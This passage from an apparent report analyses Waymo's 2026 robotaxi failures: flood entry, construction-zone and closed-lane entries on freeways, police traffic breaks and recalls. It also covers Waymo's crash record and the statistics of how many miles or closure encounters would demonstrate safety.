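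The car had detected the water but may have lacked information about its depth, since cameras and lidar mostly measure the surface, and a shallow puddle can look like a deep one. More recordings of floods would help a network estimate depth from clues such as kerbs and other cars' wheels. They would not settle how the car should act when it remains unsure, which depends on how the training objective or a rule weighs the danger of deep water against the danger of stopping on a fast road.

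The restrictions don't show whether more data would fix the problem. A car that stays away from flooded roads won't drive into the water, whether its weakness comes from too few examples or a badly chosen rule. The restrictions also work only if someone can predict where the flood will be. Any restriction based on weather wouldn't cover flooding from a burst water main on a dry day.

### Construction zones on freeways

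Waymo's longest series of repairs concerns how its cars handle freeway closures for roadworks. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active work zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled 3,871 cars.

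Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes. The cars either didn't recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway. A car that doesn't recognise a construction zone may need more examples of cones and signs. If it recognises the zone but enters anyway to avoid something else, it needs to weigh dangers differently, and more pictures of cones wouldn't change that weighting. The report joins the two causes with "and/or", so it's unclear how many of the cars had each fault.

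The June update addressed both. It improved recognition, gave construction zones higher priority over other hazards and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its procedures for identifying planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one. Advance information about closures is a new input that makes the car rely less on what it can recognise from the road, though it doesn't help with unannounced closures.

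Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, its cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three of its cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

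California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to keep its cars off the state's freeways, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By 17 November, Waymo had paused freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November but was still working on the remedy, and its cars are staying off freeways for now (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). Waymo says that none of the closed-lane events caused a collision or an injury.

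### What the freeway failures have in common

All 13 entries named in the June filing happened on just three days. This is what Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mean by a reproducible error. If one car's software mishandles a closure, the next car's may too, because every car runs much the same program. Human drivers make more varied mistakes, so seven of them are less likely to make the same one at the same set of cones.

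It also makes the number of cars that entered closures a poor measure of progress. Seven entries at one closure may all come from a single weakness, while eight entries at eight closures could come from several. The total depends partly on how many Waymo cars arrive before somebody notices the problem. The share of closures that at least one car entered would be a better measure, but outsiders don't know how many closures the cars correctly avoided.

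The failures are hard to blame on just too few encounters with construction zones. When Waymo searched for long-tail situations, including construction zones, about one mile in 3,100 qualified. At that rate, 200 million miles would include about 65,000 such miles. Only some would involve construction, and far fewer would involve freeways, where Waymo offered rides in only five areas. But construction zones are still much more common than the once-in-100-million-mile events for which Tesla needs its large fleet.

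The failure may have returned in October because the training data didn't cover enough kinds of closure. Workers space cones differently, park lorries among them and leave gaps for their own vehicles, so even thousands of recordings might miss the arrangement that confuses the car. Or the June update may not have fully corrected the car's priorities. To distinguish between these explanations, Waymo could replay the October closures while giving the car perfect information about which lanes were closed. If the car still entered those lanes, more training in recognising closures wouldn't fix the failure.

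The failures also show that a separate check isn't enough, since Waymo's validation layer evidently didn't keep these cars out of closed lanes. It may have relied on the same mistaken description of the road as the networks, or lacked a suitable rule.

### Police officers and traffic breaks

The day after the three cars entered closed lanes, another Waymo car came up behind a police "traffic break" on a California freeway. In a traffic break, a patrol car with flashing lights weaves slowly across every lane to hold back the vehicles behind it. The Waymo car tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

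In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls meeting a traffic break for the first time after moving to California. Hogan was confused and had no rule or earlier example to follow, but guessed what the police wanted, slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. Marcus and Chollet think learned drivers lack this ability. Waymo's system didn't make such a guess in this case, though one failure doesn't show that its networks never can.

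Hogan expects Waymo to solve such problems as they arise, "recall by recall". This resembles the process of driving, failing and fixing that Koopman doubted in 2018, so its success depends on whether what Waymo learns about traffic breaks also helps its cars follow other improvised instructions.

Waymo's second recall of 19 November covered cars that might not stay stopped after a traffic officer's hand signal, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). The recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had already finished updating the cars on 6 November.

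A human driver would normally assume that an officer who disappears behind a passing lorry still wants the traffic to wait. To do the same, the car has to remember the last instruction and decide how long it applies. A network could learn this from enough recordings of hidden officers, if its inputs go back far enough. If they cover only the last few seconds, more recordings won't help once the officer has been hidden for longer than that. A programmer could instead write a rule that an instruction to stop applies until the officer or another authority cancels it. The public accounts don't describe which approach Waymo took.

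As in the school-bus cases, the car recognised a reason to stop but then moved off too soon. The stated causes vary, and include a misjudgement about blocking a bus, a wrong answer from a person and an officer who was out of sight. Still, the pattern suggests that Waymo should examine how its system decides that a stop is over, as well as how it recognises buses and officers. Changing how the system decides when to move off might prevent failures in situations that have never been recorded.

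### Repairing the software or avoiding the situation

Narrowing the operational design domain, the conditions in which a car may drive itself, protects people immediately, even if nobody knows what caused the failure. Waymo did this within hours of the flood event, even though the car was empty, and it restricted freeway driving in April, May and November. But it refused to stop driving during school hours in Austin, although there had been far more incidents there and they involved children in the road.

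Waymo had a reason to treat the cases differently, since it believed it had already fixed the school-bus fault. The January violations show why a company might wait before trusting that a fix has worked. School buses run at predictable times, so Waymo could easily have paused service during those times, though it would have lost more than eight hours of service a day. Police officers would be much harder to avoid, because one may start directing traffic at any junction. Waymo had little choice but to change the software for that failure.

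Keeping driverless cars off freeways also means they record no new closures there, and Waymo considers driverless miles irreplaceable. Test drivers can still record closures, and engineers can simulate them, but Waymo would learn more slowly how its software behaves at real ones.

### Waymo's crash record

The fleet that had these failures has a very good crash record. According to Rivers, Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In an earlier comparison, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who worked at Waymo, found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than the human benchmark over 56.7 million driverless miles, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

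A reduction this large is unlikely to be due to chance or the method alone, even though Waymo has an obvious interest in these comparisons and they depend on which human benchmark is chosen. The roads, the cars and the reporting of minor crashes can also differ between the two groups. If human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had two, that would be 95% fewer, and we could be 95% confident that the true reduction was at least 84%.

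The peer-reviewed comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about freeways. It also counts only crashes, and Waymo reports no collisions from the closed-lane events or from the fault in the 2025 school-bus recall, so those failures don't affect its crash rate. A fleet could pass stopped school buses every week without raising its crash rate until a car hit a child. NHTSA and NTSB are separately investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

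Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, as five did on East Oltorf Street. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers do this before it decided on the December recall. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it encountered. Waymo has not published that figure for its own cars.

### How many miles would demonstrate safety

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet needs a long time to demonstrate a low rate. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how long in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same formula as for other rare events, a fleet with a true rate of r deaths per mile has a chance of e^(−rN) of driving N miles without a death. To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is at least as good as people, this chance must be no more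 than 5% at the human rate. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, rN has to be about 3, and

N = 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo reported 200 million miles in August 2026. Over that distance, a fleet with the human death rate would still have about an 11% chance of no deaths. Any death raises the number of miles required, as the table shows for the same confidence level.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below the human one |
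|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 964 million |

A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20%, because the estimate requires about 96 deaths. Serious crashes are much more common than deaths, so Waymo can already show a clear improvement in those.

The calculation treats the fleet as one unchanging driver, but Waymo keeps replacing its software. The school-bus fault appeared with one release, although the features that kept cars from blocking buses were older. Safe miles driven before August 2025 therefore couldn't have revealed the fault. Those miles are still good evidence about Waymo's methods and about behaviour the new release didn't change. But demonstrating the same result for the new version alone would take another 275 million miles.

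### A good average with a repeatable failure

Suppose a car enters every closed lane of one unusual kind. If it meets such a closure on one trip in 100,000, and one entry in 1,000 ends in a serious crash, the failure causes one serious crash in 100 million trips, or 500 million miles at five miles a trip. A fleet that failed at every such closure would still have about a two-in-three chance of driving 200 million miles without a serious crash from this failure, so its crash record could be excellent.

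Waymo's average risk is more useful to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver, but someone repairing the freeway needs to know how often the cars enter a closed lane. California's regulator acted on the risk of cars entering closed lanes without waiting for a collision, and it didn't need to dispute Waymo's average to do so.

Kalra and Paddock's formula is much less discouraging when applied to encounters instead of miles. Suppose Waymo's cars passed 2,000 freeway closures a month and wrongly entered eight of them, a failure rate of 0.4%. After a repair, 750 closures in a row without a wrong entry would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen, since 3 ÷ 0.004 is 750. At 2,000 closures a month, this would take about eleven days. The closures would have to differ, because a thousand cars passing the same cones would repeat nearly the same test. Waymo could publish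 such counts for each software version, along with what it had retrained, so that outsiders could check whether a repair worked and whether new data was responsible.
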